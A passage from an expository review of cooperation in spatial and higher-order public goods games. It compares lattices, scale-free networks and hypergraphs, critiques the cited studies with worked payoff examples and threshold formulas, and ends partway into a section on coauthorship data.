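In the two-person game, physicists had found that the effect of noise depends on whether the lattice contains triangles. The square lattice has no triangles. The *kagome* lattice also gives each player four neighbours, but it is a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners, so each player belongs to two of them. *Phase diagrams for Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005) compares structures in which every player has four neighbours and finds the kagome lattice qualitatively different from the rest. Cooperators do best at some intermediate noise level K on lattices without triangles, but they do best as K approaches zero where overlapping triangles span the whole lattice.

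Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, asked whether the same holds when groups play. They ran each of the following structures twice, once with two-person games and once with the neighbourhood-group rule:

- the square lattice (four neighbours, g = 5), without triangles
- the honeycomb lattice (three neighbours, g = 4), without triangles
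- a random network in which everyone has four neighbours (g = 5), with hardly any triangles
- the triangular lattice (six neighbours, g = 7), full of triangles

The lattices were 400 to 1,600 players on a side. For each K, the team looked for the lowest r at which cooperators survived.

With two-person games, the earlier pattern returned. On the square lattice, the critical r was lowest at an intermediate K and rose to 1 both as K approached zero and as K became very large, so the lattice did not help cooperators at either extreme. On the triangular lattice, the critical r kept falling as K fell.

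The difference between lattices disappeared with groups. On all four structures, the critical r was lowest as K approached zero, as it had been for two-person games on the triangular lattice. The square lattice also supported cooperators at a lower r with groups of five than with pairs at every K, although defectors survived up to a slightly higher r.

Szolnoki and colleagues explain this by *effective links*. Players in the same group affect each other's payoffs even if the lattice does not link them, so the group game closes triangles that the lattice leaves open. The triangular lattice serves as a control because it already has triangles. There, moving from pairs to groups of seven shifted the critical r but did not change the shape of the curve.

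"Topology independent" in the title refers to that shape. It does not mean that every lattice has the same critical r.

### Why an effective link helps

*Cooperation in noisy case* (2006) explains the role of triangles with the example of three cooperators who fill one triangle and are surrounded by defectors. Suppose they play two-person games on the kagome lattice at r = 0.9, with almost no noise. Each of the three has two cooperating neighbours and earns 1.4. A defector beside them has one cooperating neighbour and earns 0.9, so it may copy that neighbour and cooperate. The next defector, who forms a triangle with the newcomer and one of the original three, then has two cooperating neighbours and earns 1.8. But that original cooperator is also linked to the newcomer, so it now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 2.3, which is more than the defector earns and keeps it safe.

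On the square lattice the nearest equivalent is a block of four cooperators. Suppose a fifth player, Q, has just joined them:

| cooperator | P, a cooperator | X, a defector |
|---|---|---|
| cooperator | cooperator | Q, the newcomer |

X now has two cooperating neighbours, P and Q. P also has two, and has gained nothing from Q's conversion because P and Q are not linked. With two-person games, X earns 1.8 and P earns 1.4, so P is likely to copy X and the block starts to break up.

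In the group game P and Q share two groups, one centred on X and one centred on the cooperator below P. Q's contributions therefore reach P, and the ranking flips:

| Game at r = 0.9 | P earns | X earns | P is ahead if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person games | 1.4 | 1.8 | r > 1 |
| Only the group centred on each player | 1.7 | 1.8 | r > 1 |
| All five groups | 6.7 | 6.3 | r > 0.83 |

The middle row shows Szabó and Hauert's shortcut, which has groups of five but no income from unlinked players. P does as badly against X there as in the two-person game. The overlap between groups protects P, and a group payoff alone does not provide that overlap. Larger blocks can survive at a lower r, so 0.83 is not the threshold for the whole lattice.

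### Groups of hundreds

Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, tested groups of 5 to 445 players on the square lattice. The critical r fell as groups grew, and fell most when players could copy only their four nearest neighbours. It showed no sign of returning to 1, the value for a well-mixed population. That return might have been expected if joint membership creates effective links, since very large groups would then connect nearly everyone nearby.

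This happens because, at the border between cooperators and defectors, a player one step closer to the cooperators' side has an extra column of cooperating co-players, and this column is longer in larger groups. At a straight border, a cooperator earns more than the defector beside it if r is above 0.45 in groups of 5, or above about 0.06 in roughly round groups of 301.

Cooperators can still lose after winning at the border. In Szolnoki and Perc's snapshots for groups of 301 at r = 0.24, cooperators first spread through the defectors' territory, but then the few surviving defectors spread and take over completely. In a version where players could copy anyone they shared a group with, cooperators in groups of 445 at r = 0.6 also rose to near-dominance before dying out. With groups of 5, they declined steadily from the start.

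Defectors are most dangerous when they are rare. Five defectors side by side can fill a group of five and leave its pot empty, but in a group of 301 they shrink the pot by less than 2%, so they keep earning well long after their neighbours start copying them.

Large groups again help cooperators only in terms of r, the multiplication factor R divided by group size. In groups of 301, cooperators still died out at r = 0.24, where R is about 72. A public good that multiplies contributions seventyfold is hard to imagine unless many people can enjoy it at once without using it up.

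Szolnoki and Perc also state that large groups link so many players indirectly that the structure of the network becomes "practically irrelevant", and Perc and colleagues repeat the claim in their review. The simulations supporting this claim used only the square lattice.

### Where triangles still matter

Exact calculations under weak selection, where payoffs barely affect who copies whom, limit that claim. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, calculated the critical R for networks on which every position looks the same, including all the lattices above. Under the Fermi rule, it is R = g in a large population, with or without triangles. The structure therefore doesn't help cooperation there, which agrees with what Javarone and Battiston saw at high noise.

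Under the death-birth rule, the critical value is

R = g² / (g + 2 + (g − 1)² p₃).

Here p₃ is the probability that a random walk along the links is back at its starting point after three steps. Only a triangle allows that, so p₃ is zero on the square lattice with four neighbours and the critical R is 25/7, about 3.57. The formula gives the following values:

| Network | g | p₃ | Critical R | Critical r |
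|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, 4 neighbours | 5 | 0 | 3.57 | 0.71 |
| Kagome lattice, 4 neighbours | 5 | 1/16 | 3.13 | 0.63 |
| Square lattice, 24 neighbours | 25 | 1/48 | 16.0 | 0.64 |
| Any such network without triangles, 24 neighbours | 25 | 0 | 23.1 | 0.93 |

Drawn triangles therefore lower the threshold even in the group game, and they matter more in groups of 25 than in groups of 5. This does not contradict the simulations of Szolnoki and colleagues, who used the Fermi rule and varied the noise, but it means that under some update rules effective links cannot replace real ones.

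Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, found the same split on irregular networks. They started with a ring of 100 players, each linked to the two nearest on either side, and rewired links at random, which destroys triangles. The critical R rose, but it rose markedly only under the death-birth rule. They attribute this to how far income and competition reach across the network. In the group game, a player's income comes from players up to two steps away. Under the Fermi rule, a player competes with someone one step away, while under death-birth the competitors are all neighbours of the player who is about to copy, so they are two steps apart. Only the combination of group income and death-birth competition reaches far enough for triangles to matter.

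Under the death-birth rule, the formula for two-person games, which compares the benefit-to-cost ratio with the number of neighbours, translates into r above 0.8 on the square lattice, while the group game needs only r above 0.71. Guo, Meng and Li (2025), in *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions*, likewise attribute the changed threshold to the groups centred on neighbours, which connect a player to its neighbours' neighbours.

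### Which graph the results count against

Perc and colleagues take the lattice results as evidence that group interactions are more than the sum of the corresponding pairwise ones. But moving from pairs to groups of five both enlarges the pot and triples the number of people who affect a player's income, from 4 to 12. In a linear game, a group's payoffs can be split into payments between pairs, so a second graph linking each player to those 12 people, with links weighted 2, 2 and 1 as in the grid above, would reproduce every payoff exactly. The original lattice would still determine who copies whom.

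The neighbourhood-group rule is right by assumption on the lattice, so the lattice doesn't conceal any groups either. The physicists' real groups, by contrast, existed independently of the rule. The mistake on the lattice is to treat the drawn links as a map of who affects whom. Someone who did so would predict from the absence of triangles that a little noise helps cooperators, but in the group game it doesn't.

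Wei and colleagues also criticise graphs for leaving some members of a group unlinked, whereas a hypergraph connects them all. On the square lattice, only 4 of the 10 pairs in a group have a link. Whether that is a defect depends on the population. Farmers who draw on the same river may all affect one another's harvests but see only the fields next door. Connecting everyone would also change the result, since in Szolnoki and Perc's simulations large groups helped cooperators least when players could copy all their co-players.

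## Scale-free networks: do well-connected players help cooperation?

On a lattice, everyone belongs to the same number of groups. In social networks, a few people usually have many links and most have few. The standard model of such a population is the *scale-free network*, in which the share of players with d links falls off as a power of d, often close to d^(−3). Researchers call the best-connected players hubs and poorly connected ones leaves.

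Most of the papers below grow their networks with a method by Barabási and Albert. Players join one at a time, and each newcomer tends to link to players who already have many links. If every newcomer makes two links, players have four links on average, the same as on the square lattice. But half the players have only two, and about one in seventy has 20 or more.

In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that scale-free networks favour cooperation in two-person games. In 2008, with Marta Santos, they extended the claim to public goods games in a *Nature* paper that became the starting point for most later work on hubs.

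### The 2008 result

The 2008 model uses the neighbourhood-group rule, which produces groups of very different sizes on a scale-free network. As Perc and colleagues describe it, all players update their strategies at the same time, using proportional imitation and comparing total payoffs. Santos, Santos and Pacheco ran two versions of the model, one with a fixed cost per game and one with a fixed cost per player.

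To compare networks, they divided R by the average group size, which is the average number of links plus one. With a fixed cost per player, cooperation was viable on scale-free networks once this ratio reached 0.3. For an average group of five, that means R = 1.5. Perc and colleagues say this ratio is less than half the critical value for lattices, although lattice thresholds range from below 0.5 to above 0.9 depending on the model. Cooperators also took over the scale-free networks completely at values of R too low for any cooperation on regular networks, where everyone has the same number of links.

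With a fixed cost per game, the gain was much smaller. Peña and Rochat call it moderate.

According to *Seeking the roots of collective cooperation*, a 2008 press release from Francisco Santos's university, cooperation does best when "the act of giving is more important than the amount given". In the model, this means that a player with 99 links who puts 0.01 of a unit into each pot counts as a cooperator just as much as a player with two links who puts in a third of a unit. Neighbours copy the decision to contribute, but how much they put into each pot depends on their own number of links.

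### A hub and its leaves

Suppose one hub is linked to 20 leaves that have no other links, and R is 1.5. The neighbourhood-group rule produces one group of all 21 players and 20 pairs, each with the hub and one leaf. Half the leaves cooperate at the start.

With a fixed cost per player, a cooperating hub puts 1/21 of a unit into each of its groups, and a cooperating leaf puts 1/2 into each of its two. The hub gets 3.75 from what the ten cooperating leaves put into their pairs, 0.36 from the large pot, and 0.71 from its own contributions to the pairs. Subtracting the one unit it contributed leaves it with 3.82. A defecting leaf gets only 0.40, so it is likely to copy the hub.

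A defecting hub would do slightly better at first, with 4.11, and its leaves would copy it too. But then its income dries up:

| Hub's payoff at R = 1.5 | Half the leaves cooperate | All leaves have copied the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, fixed cost per player | 3.82 | 7.93 |
| Defects, fixed cost per player | 4.11 | 0 |
| Cooperates, fixed cost per game | 2.29 | 10.50 |
| Defects, fixed cost per game | 8.21 | 0 |

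Peña and Rochat describe this process for two such hubs that are linked, when everyone cooperates except one hub. Typically, the defecting hub's leaves first copy it and defect too. The other hub, still surrounded by cooperators, now earns more, so the defecting hub copies it and returns to cooperation, and its leaves follow.

A defecting hub eventually lowers its own payoff by turning its leaves into defectors, but the cost rule affects how long it earns more than a cooperating hub before then. With a fixed cost per player, cooperating lowers the hub's payoff by a net 0.28. If a cooperating hub and a defecting hub each start with ten cooperating leaves, the cooperating one earns more once each has converted one leaf. With a fixed cost per game, cooperating lowers the hub's payoff by 5.93, and each hub has to convert four leaves before the cooperating one earns more. During that time, the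 cooperating hub may copy a defecting hub that is earning much more.

All this depends on players comparing total payoffs. The cooperating hub earns 3.82 from 21 games, or 0.18 per game, while the defecting leaf earns 0.40 from two games, or 0.20 per game. If players compared averages, no defecting leaf would copy the hub in this example.

The leaves also wrongly infer from the hub's success that cooperating would raise their own payoffs. When a defecting leaf copies the cooperating hub, its payoff falls from 0.40 to −0.19. The hub earns more because it plays many games, which the leaf cannot copy. Even when everyone cooperates, a leaf earns 0.13 and the hub 7.93.

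Similar inequality occurs beyond this example. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) examined a range of social goods and networks, and found that uneven networks can enhance prosocial behaviour but often leave most of the benefits with a few well-connected individuals, while many others have low or negative payoffs. Another press release about the 2008 paper, *How a simple mathematic formula is starting to explain the bizarre prevalence* (2008), associated a fixed cost per player with a much fairer distribution of wealth. In the example above, however, a fixed cost per player makes payoffs less equal. When everyone cooperates, the hub earns about 62 times as much as a leaf, compared with 10.5 times under a fixed cost per game.

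### Hubs in two-person games

The hub mechanism also works when games have only two players. In *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009) tested both cost rules with a separate two-person public goods game on each link. Their networks had 1,000 players with four links on average, and players followed the Fermi rule with a high β of 10.

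On regular networks, defectors dominated throughout the range of the dilemma, from R = 1 to R = 2. On scale-free networks, cooperators could dominate even with a fixed cost per game, and they did much better when each split one unit among all their games. In networks that grow without newcomers favouring well-connected players, the number of links varies less from player to player, and splitting the cost helped less. Pacheco and colleagues think real social networks lie somewhere between the regular and scale-free extremes.

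They also worked out when a cooperating hub earns more than a defecting neighbour. As the hub gains links, this condition becomes easier to meet with a split cost but harder with a fixed cost per game, because each link adds another game the hub must contribute to in full. In simulations at R = 1.8 with a fixed cost per game, cooperation could hardly survive once players had more than about ten links on average, while with a split cost it survived up to roughly four times that number.

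The team also placed cooperators and defectors on scale-free networks in many random arrangements in which everyone had at least one neighbour of their own kind. For each arrangement, they calculated whether the number of cooperators was more likely to rise or fall at the next step. With a fixed cost per game, cooperators tended to decrease when they were rare and increase when they were above a certain share of the population. With a split cost, they tended to increase starting from a share below 1%, at both R = 1.25 and R = 1.5.

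Hubs can therefore help cooperators when all groups are the same size, at least for groups of two. The 2008 public goods version adds large groups.

### What the number of links decides

Under the neighbourhood-group rule, a player's number of links determines how many groups it belongs to, the size of the group centred on it and, with a fixed cost per player, how much it contributes to each pot. A modeller who replaces a lattice with a scale-free network changes all of these at once, and so cannot tell which of them helped cooperation.

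Variation in group size gives hubs a further advantage. In the example with 20 leaves, the hub puts nearly all of its contribution into pots of two, where it gets back half of the multiplied amount. A cooperating leaf has to put half of its unit into the pot of 21, where it gets almost nothing back. At R = 1.5, each unit contributed returns 0.72 to the hub and 0.41 to the leaf. The dilemma is milder for the hub, whose behaviour influences others most, as a by-product of how the rule draws groups.

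When all groups are the same size, that advantage disappears, because a contributed unit returns the same r in every pot. A player with k memberships who cooperates instead of defecting therefore gives up

- k(1 − r) with a fixed cost per game, and
- 1 − r with a fixed cost per player.

At r = 0.6, a hub with 30 memberships gives up 12 under the first cost rule and 0.4 under the second. Under both rules, the amount it receives from others grows with the number of groups it belongs to. So with a fixed cost per player, a hub can collect from 30 pots while giving up no more than a player who belongs to one group.

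Real groups often stay small even around well-connected people, as the physicists' teams did, but researchers still use the neighbourhood-group rule. In *The impact of heterogeneous interpersonal relationships on promoting cooperation under the reputation*, for example, each player on a scale-free network plays one more game than it has neighbours and contributes one unit to each game.

### Equal groups, unequal memberships

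Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez (2011), in *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*, separated the number of groups a player belongs to from the size of those groups. Each population had 5,000 players, and all its groups were the same size (3, 4 or 5). They built the groups one at a time. A player who did not yet belong to a group started one and chose the other members from the whole population.

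How the newcomers chose determined how evenly memberships were spread:

- In the *even* network, they chose at random. Most players then had a number of memberships fairly close to the average.
- In the *scale-free* network, they chose players in proportion to the memberships those players already had, which produced hubs.

The average number of groups per player was the same in both, and close to the group size. Half the players cooperated at the start. Players compared total payoffs and could copy anyone they shared a group with. The team ran each simulation for about 50,000 rounds, measured cooperation over another 10,000, and averaged 100 runs for each value of r.

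Under proportional imitation and a fixed cost per game, cooperation began near r = 0.5 on both networks, for all three group sizes. This is well below the threshold of r = 1 in a well-mixed population, so both networks helped cooperators. But hubs did not lower the threshold below that of the even network, and they slowed the rise in cooperation above it. Cooperation rose sharply on the even network and only slowly on the scale-free one, especially in groups of 4 and 5.

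Runs ended differently on the two networks, which the averages don't show. On the even network, one strategy always took over completely. On the scale-free network, some runs reached full cooperation while others settled into a mixture, with fewer cooperators in the mixture when groups were larger. An average of 60% cooperation there doesn't mean that a typical run had 60% cooperators.

With a fixed cost per player, cooperation on the scale-free network began at about r = 0.2, while the threshold on the even network did not change. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues explain that cooperating hubs benefit from the new cost rule because they no longer pay more than other cooperators, while defecting hubs gain nothing from it because they never paid. At high r, however, the even network again had more cooperation in groups of 4 and 5, because many runs on the scale-free network still ended with defectors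 in the population.

With a threshold of r = 0.2, cooperation can also spread when it brings the population no gain. In groups of three, this threshold corresponds to R = 0.6, at which a population of cooperators loses 0.4 units per player. In groups of five, it corresponds to R = 1, at which a population of cooperators only breaks even. As among the physicists, cooperation spreads at these values because players copy rich hubs.

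The other two update rules gave these results:

| Update rule | Fixed cost per game | Fixed cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Both begin near r = 0.5; even network rises faster | Scale-free begins near 0.2, even near 0.5; even network ahead at high r in groups of 4 and 5 |
| Moran | No difference between the networks | Scale-free begins earlier, by a smaller margin |
| Copy-the-best | Both begin near r = 0.5; even network reaches full cooperation first | Scale-free begins just above r = 0; even network reaches full cooperation well before it |

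Under copy-the-best, the scale-free network also had a range of r in which average cooperation across runs stayed near 50%. As in the artificial networks of the physics study, each run quickly ended in full cooperation or full defection, probably depending on whether the hubs started as cooperators or defectors. Since half the players started as cooperators, about half the runs ended in each state.

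The paper's results do not support its conclusion that copy-the-best reverses the outcome found under proportional imitation, since the even network does better at high r under both rules. Three of the six combinations had a fixed cost per player, and the scale-free network had the lower threshold in all of them. When the cost was fixed per game, it never clearly did better on both the threshold and the approach to full cooperation.

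### Group size, cost or imitation?

In the 2011 study, with a fixed cost per player, the threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.2 between two networks whose groups were all the same size, so the spread of memberships clearly had an effect of its own. Perc and colleagues therefore go too far when they read the study as evidence that group structure, rather than the distribution of links, determines whether cooperation evolves. The study counts against the narrower claim that uneven networks help cooperation regardless of the cost to cooperators.

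It also doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because it changed two things from the 2008 model. It made all groups the same size, and it let every member of a group copy every other member. Under the neighbourhood-group rule, many of a hub's leaves can copy only the hub, which protects cooperation. In the earlier example, cooperating leaves earn −0.23 next to a cooperating hub, and defecting leaves earn 0.40. If the leaves could copy one another, the cooperators would have a reason to switch to defecting.

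Peña and Rochat tested this by keeping the neighbourhood groups of a scale-free network but letting players copy anyone they shared a group with. Cooperation fell so far that the network lost almost all its advantage over regular ones. They therefore attribute the 2008 result mainly to the restriction on who copies whom, and only partly to the mixture of group sizes and memberships. The same restriction may help explain why hubs do well in two-person games with a fixed cost per game but not in the 2011 study's groups of 3 to 5, since two leaves of the same hub usually have no contact in a two-person game.

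In another set of simulations, Peña and Rochat varied memberships and group sizes independently. They gave each of them either the same value throughout or the uneven values of a scale-free network, and then assigned players to groups at random. This produced four populations:

| | Equal group sizes | Uneven group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal memberships** | The baseline | Cooperation begins at a lower r than in the baseline, but takes over completely only at a higher one |
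| **Uneven memberships** | More cooperation than with uneven group sizes alone, at every r tested | Slightly more cooperation still |

Uneven group sizes have a mixed effect because cooperators gather in the small groups, where a contribution returns more, while defectors persist in the large ones. When memberships are uneven, the whole population tends to adopt whichever strategy most hubs happen to start with. Intermediate average levels of cooperation therefore reflect the probability that the population ends in full cooperation.

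The finding that uneven memberships help, even with a fixed cost per game, seems to contradict the 2011 study. Peña and Rochat point out that the two studies use different baselines. Theirs gives every player the same number of memberships, while the 2011 baseline has a moderate spread. Both results could hold if a moderate spread is better than none and a scale-free spread is no better than a moderate one. The 2011 model would allow a direct test because it can mix random and preferential choice in any proportion, but Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues reported only the two extremes.

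The evidence on the cost rule is more consistent. Splitting one unit among all of a cooperator's games lowered the threshold on scale-free networks in the 2008 model, and again in the 2011 study, which made group sizes equal. Later work that Perc and colleagues review found similar effects. Cooperation suffered badly when cooperators with more links contributed more, and improved when those with few links contributed most. Giving the best-connected members the largest share of each pot also helped.

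The part of the 2008 claim that holds up best is that hubs make it easier for cooperation to get started if cooperating costs them little and others judge them by their total earnings. The figure of 0.3 comes from a model in which hubs also have mostly small groups and many of their leaves copy only them. The 2011 results are a better guide to populations whose groups are all small and whose members can watch one another. In those populations, a few hubs could bring in the first cooperators earlier but leave full cooperation further off.

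## A model that takes groups as its basic unit

The neighbourhood-group rule builds groups out of links. In 2021, Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues introduced a model that instead starts from a list of groups and has no links between pairs. Their population is a hypergraph, and the members of each group share a pot and can learn from one another.

### One step of the game

Each step changes the strategy of at most one player:

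1. Pick a player at random, and then pick one of that player's groups at random.
2. Let every member of that group play the public goods game in all the groups it belongs to. Cooperators pay one unit in each.
3. Average each member's payoff over the games it played.
4. Compare the chosen player with the group's best earner. The player copies that member's strategy with a probability equal to the payoff gap divided by the largest gap possible.

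When all groups have g members and r is below 1, the largest possible payoff gap is r(g − 2) + 1. This is the difference between the highest payoff, r(g − 1), which a defector gets when all other members cooperate, and the lowest, r − 1, which a cooperator gets when all other members defect.

Suppose g = 3 and r = 0.8, and the computer has picked player A and the group ABC. A defects, while B and C cooperate. Each of the three also belongs to one other group. A's other group contains only defectors, B's contains only cooperators, and C is the only cooperator in its other group.

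| Player | Payoff in ABC | Payoff in the other group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a defector | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B, a cooperator | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| C, a cooperator | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

A earns the most from the shared pot, but B has the highest average, 0.2 above A's. The largest possible gap is 1.8, so A becomes a cooperator with probability 0.2/1.8, or about 11%. B's lead comes entirely from a group that A does not belong to. Cooperation can spread below r = 1 only if enough cooperators are in B's position rather than C's.

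### Few groups and many

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues first ran the game on *uniform random hypergraphs*, in which every possible set of g players is equally likely to be a group. They used 1,000 players, with groups of 2, 3, 4 or 5, and ran the game for 10,000 time steps. On average, each player updated once per time step.

A random hypergraph with too few groups is split into separate pieces. It becomes connected when players belong to about ln N groups on average, where N is the number of players. For 1,000 players, that average is 6.9, which takes 3,454 pairs or 1,382 groups of five. With this minimum number of groups, cooperators survived at values of r below 1, and the critical r was lower in larger groups.

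Wei and colleagues later used the same kind of hypergraph and copying rule, and their results quantify this. In groups of three, cooperation could not sustain itself at r = 0.775 and barely did so at 0.825. In groups of four, the corresponding values were 0.72 and 0.77. The critical R is therefore about 2.4 in groups of three and 3 in groups of four. As on the lattices, cooperation in larger groups requires a lower r but a higher R.

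When Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues added more groups, the critical r rose towards 1, the value for a well-mixed population. The example with A and B suggests why. B belongs to only two groups, so the friendly one makes up half of B's average. If B belonged to 50 groups, the friendly one would hardly affect the average, and the other 49 would resemble the population at large. As people join more groups, cooperators and defectors meet nearly the same mixture of people and differ only in what they contribute.

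Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, derived a formula for this effect. They assume that every player belongs to exactly k groups, that payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom, and that players copy by a death-birth rule. For groups of two and three, a single cooperator then has a better chance of taking over a large population than it would by luck alone if

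r > k/(k + 1).

When each player belongs to two groups, the critical r is 0.67. It rises to 0.88 with seven groups and 0.97 with 35. For pairs on the square lattice, where k = 4, the formula gives the familiar 0.8.

The formula also casts doubt on Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues' explanation for the advantage of larger groups. They regard a hypergraph with larger groups as sparser because the minimum number of groups is a much smaller fraction of all possible groups when g is large. But a player in seven groups of five has about 28 co-players, compared with seven for a player in seven pairs, so the hypergraph with larger groups is denser by that measure. Under the assumptions of Sheng and colleagues, the critical r is the same for groups of two and three when the number of memberships is the same. The advantage of larger groups in the simulations may therefore depend on players responding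 strongly to payoffs.

Stopping the simulations too early does not explain this. In a well-mixed population, the time until one strategy is down to its last player is roughly ln(N − 1) times the largest possible payoff gap, divided by the distance of r from 1. For groups of five at r = 0.8, that is about 117 steps, and the simulations ran for 10,000. Cooperators would still be dying out at the end only if r were within about 0.003 of 1.

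Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues present the match with the replicator equation as their main theoretical result, and they fairly call the model "effectively a null model". Their derivation assumes that all players have statistically identical surroundings, which implies that cooperators emerge only when R is above g, just as in a population without structure. The simulations differ from this result when players belong to few groups, but the difference shrinks with every group added. On a random hypergraph, cooperators benefit from belonging to few groups, as they also do in networks of pairs, and listing the groups correctly doesn't by itself help them.

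### The earlier threshold near 0.5

In their 2011 study of equal-sized groups, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found that cooperation began near r = 0.5, well below the roughly 0.8 for groups of three in the hypergraph model. In both studies, cooperators contributed a fixed amount to each game, and players copied others with a probability proportional to the payoff gap. The models differ in several other respects, so any explanation of the difference in thresholds is an inference.

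Whom players compare themselves with can be ruled out as an explanation. Players in the 2011 study compared themselves with a random co-player rather than the best earner, but when Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues tried a random co-player in their own model, the critical r stayed the same.

The number of memberships probably accounts for part of the difference. Players in the 2011 study belonged to three to five groups on average, compared with 6.9 in the sparsest hypergraphs of 2021. The formula of Sheng and colleagues gives a critical r of 0.75 for three memberships and 0.87 for 6.9. This increase is in the right direction but too small, and it comes from a model with a different update rule. The 2011 threshold also stayed near 0.5 when group size and average memberships rose together from 3 to 5, possibly because more memberships raised it while larger groups lowered it.

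The other likely reason is that the 2011 players compared total payoffs. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (2013) found that cooperation in two-person games is much harder to achieve when players compare averages. This matters only if some people play more games than others, since otherwise averaging divides everybody's payoff by the same number. The number of memberships varied moderately even in the more uniform of the two 2011 networks, so comparing totals could have helped cooperation there. Running the hypergraph model with three memberships per player, once with totals and once with averages, would show how much each of the two differences contributes.

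### Hubs without an advantage

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues then gave players unequal numbers of memberships while keeping the total number of groups at the minimum. Moderate inequality did not change the critical r. In a second family of hypergraphs, the share of players with k memberships fell as a power of k. The most unequal cases followed k^(−2), which allows even larger hubs than the k^(−3) of the 2011 study. In this family, the critical r moved closer to 1 as inequality grew.

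This is the opposite of what Santos, Santos and Pacheco reported for scale-free graphs. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to the loss of isolated regions. Below r = 1, cooperators survive in pockets that have little contact with defectors, such as B's second group in the example. If one member of that group is a hub that also belongs to a hundred other groups, it keeps meeting successful defectors elsewhere, eventually copies one, and then defects in B's group too. Because the number of groups is fixed, the hubs' many memberships also leave fewer for everyone else, and few groups remain without a hub. Strong inequality therefore acts much like adding groups, since both connect every pocket to the rest of the population.

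Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues also give a second, more mathematical explanation, which is less convincing. The replicator equation holds on a hypergraph if the number of groups a player belongs to carries no information about how many its co-players belong to. They show that moderate inequality meets this condition and strong inequality violates it. But a violation should make the equation less accurate, and the simulations came closest to its threshold of r = 1 where the condition failed. Unlike the correlation between memberships, the loss of isolated pockets explains the direction of the change.

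The choice to average payoffs probably matters here too. On the scale-free networks of the previous section, other players copied a cooperating hub because it collected from many pots. In the hypergraph model, players are compared by their earnings per game, so a hub with a hundred games has no such advantage over a player with two. Hubs might have helped cooperation if the 2021 team had used total payoffs.

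The paper's conclusion that hierarchical structures inhibit cooperation holds for the linear game with averaged payoffs on random hypergraphs, but results from other hypergraph models give reason for caution about extending it. *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph* (2024) found that unequal memberships promote cooperation under specific update rules. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and Malizia, 2026) found that scale-free hypergraphs also promote cooperation in nonlinear games, and that the placement of the first cooperators is important.

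### Groups of different sizes

In real populations, pairs exist alongside larger teams, and a team's multiplication factor may depend on its size. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues let it grow as a power of group size,

R = a g^b,

where a sets the general level and b sets how quickly R rises with g. With b = 0, every group has the same R. With b = 1, every group has the same r, which equals a. With b above 1, larger groups give a contributor a higher return.

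Let p_g be the share of memberships that are in groups of size g. As in the calculation for the physicists, cooperation is favoured under random mixing once r averages more than 1 over all memberships, which gives the critical value

a = 1 / Σ p_g g^(b − 1).

If half of all memberships are in pairs, half are in groups of five, and b = 2, the sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 and the critical a is 0.29. Other values of b give:

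| b | Critical a | r in pairs | r in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 1.72 |

Except at b = 1, one of the two group sizes has an r above 1 at the critical point, so a player there gains by contributing, whatever the others do. At b = 2, a player who could choose separately for each group would cooperate in the groups of five and defect in the pairs. The model allows only one strategy per player, so the groups of five can support cooperation in the pairs. The formula assumes that people behave this way but doesn't test it.

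The team tested the formula on 35 mixtures of groups of 2 to 5, with b set to 0, 1, 2 and 3. Players had about 14 memberships each, twice the minimum. The predictions agreed well with the simulations but were slightly too high, as expected when players have fairly few memberships.

The formula uses shares of memberships, which are easy to confuse with shares of groups. If half of the groups are pairs and half are fives, then five-sevenths of the memberships are in fives, and the critical a at b = 2 is 0.24. Using shares of groups would give 0.29.

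### Groups from two schools

In *Randomizing hypergraphs preserving degree correlation and local clustering*, Nakajima, Shudo and Masuda (2021) ran the same game on contact groups recorded in a primary school and a high school. This is a harder test of the formula because pupils don't form groups at random.

With the same R for every group (b = 0), the formula predicted a critical value of 2.31 for the primary school, and cooperation in the simulations was almost complete at about 2.5. Nakajima and colleagues used the share of groups of each size. If they had used shares of memberships, the formula at b = 0 would give the average group size. This is higher than the value from shares of groups unless all groups are the same size, so the prediction would move towards the simulation result. With b = 1, the predicted value of 1 was consistent with the simulations.

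Although a theory that ignores structure came close to the right threshold in a real population, structure still affected how many pupils cooperated. Nakajima and colleagues compared the schools with randomised versions that kept only some of their original features. At b = 0, scrambling the group sizes had the largest effect, reducing cooperation and raising the value needed for full cooperation to about 3.3, above the 2.77 given by the formula. Cooperation was also higher when the randomised version preserved how pupils with different numbers of memberships were mixed within groups.

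At b = 1, where every group has the same r, the membership pattern again raised cooperation. So did overlap, meaning that a pupil's groups often shared a second member. *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph* likewise found that overlap generally helps cooperators. However, at b = 1 the real school had less cooperation than randomised versions that kept both the membership pattern and the overlap, so some other feature of the school must have held cooperation back.

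These comparisons are probably the best use of the 2021 model. Researchers can start with a uniform random hypergraph as a baseline, then restore features of a real population one at a time to see which matter. The study of physicists by Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues had no such baseline and changed group sizes and numbers of memberships together.

### Estimating returns from 577,886 papers

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues also tried to infer the returns that groups produce from the groups people form. They used 577,886 papers published between 1904 and 2015 in 13 journals of the American Physical Society. They represented each journal as a hypergraph, with authors as players and papers as groups. A cooperator is an author who did at least a fair share of the work.

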